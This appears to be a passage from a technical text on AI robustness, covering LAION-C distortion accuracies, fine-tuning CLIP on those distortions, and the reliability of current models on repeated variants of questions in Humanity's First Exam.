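| CLIP, large, fine-tuned | 88.6 | 57.3 | 69.8 | 24.6 |
| EVA-G, a very large transformer | 89.8 | 67.5 | 70.8 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4o | – | 54.1 | 65.1 | 36.5 |
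| Average person | – | 47.0 | 71.0 | 29.1 |
| Best person | – | 55.2 | 78.7 | 35.7 |

The fine-tuned CLIP model scores 7 points higher than the ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs and 37 points higher on LAION-C. Familiarity with the distortions can hardly explain so large a difference, so pretrained models seem to have gained some ability to handle new kinds of damage. But LAION-C distorts ordinary ImageNet photographs, and a model can score well on these by recognising the background instead of the object. Li and colleagues suspect that the best models do this at the highest severity, where stickers cover about 92% of the object. A model that relies on the surrounding water to identify a boat would fail if the boat were in a car park.

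To check that the distorted pictures still held enough information, Li and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on about 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the same six distortions. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, and fell only from 99.8% to 99.2% on clean photographs. The repair generalised extremely well and caused very little drawdown, but it required the program that produced the distortions, which developers rarely have for a shift they find in use.

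### Repeated questions and close variants

GPT-4o is now an old model, and current models can both classify pictures and answer questions about them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), 316 of the 544 questions include an image.

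The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on repeated tries. These five averaged 85.8% by that measure, and the weakest of the 18 models did far worse. The five best passed every family when one correct answer in four tries was enough, so they could do the tasks, but not reliably.

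A model gets four tries at each variant, so it must answer correctly 16 times to pass a family. If its errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would pass only 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%, of the families. The actual scores were higher, which implies that errors cluster on particular questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text. According to Rojas, the largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%).

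These figures do not measure distribution shift. A shift test compares accuracy on data like the training data with accuracy on data from a different process, and Humanity's First Exam has no such pair. Nobody outside the companies knows what the models trained on, so no one can say which questions are unfamiliar to them. Asking the same question again involves no shift, since the input is identical and only the model's random sampling differs. The close variants resemble a mild shift. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, much as ImageNet-A's photographs were chosen using a ResNet-50's errors. The failure rate is therefore probably higher than it would be on everyday questions chosen at random.

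The result does complicate the measurement of repairs. The negative flip rate relies on an unrepaired network always giving the same answer to the same input. If the network's answers vary, some inputs will seem to be regression faults even if no weight has changed. A developer repairing such a model would first have to run the old version twice and count how often its answers change.
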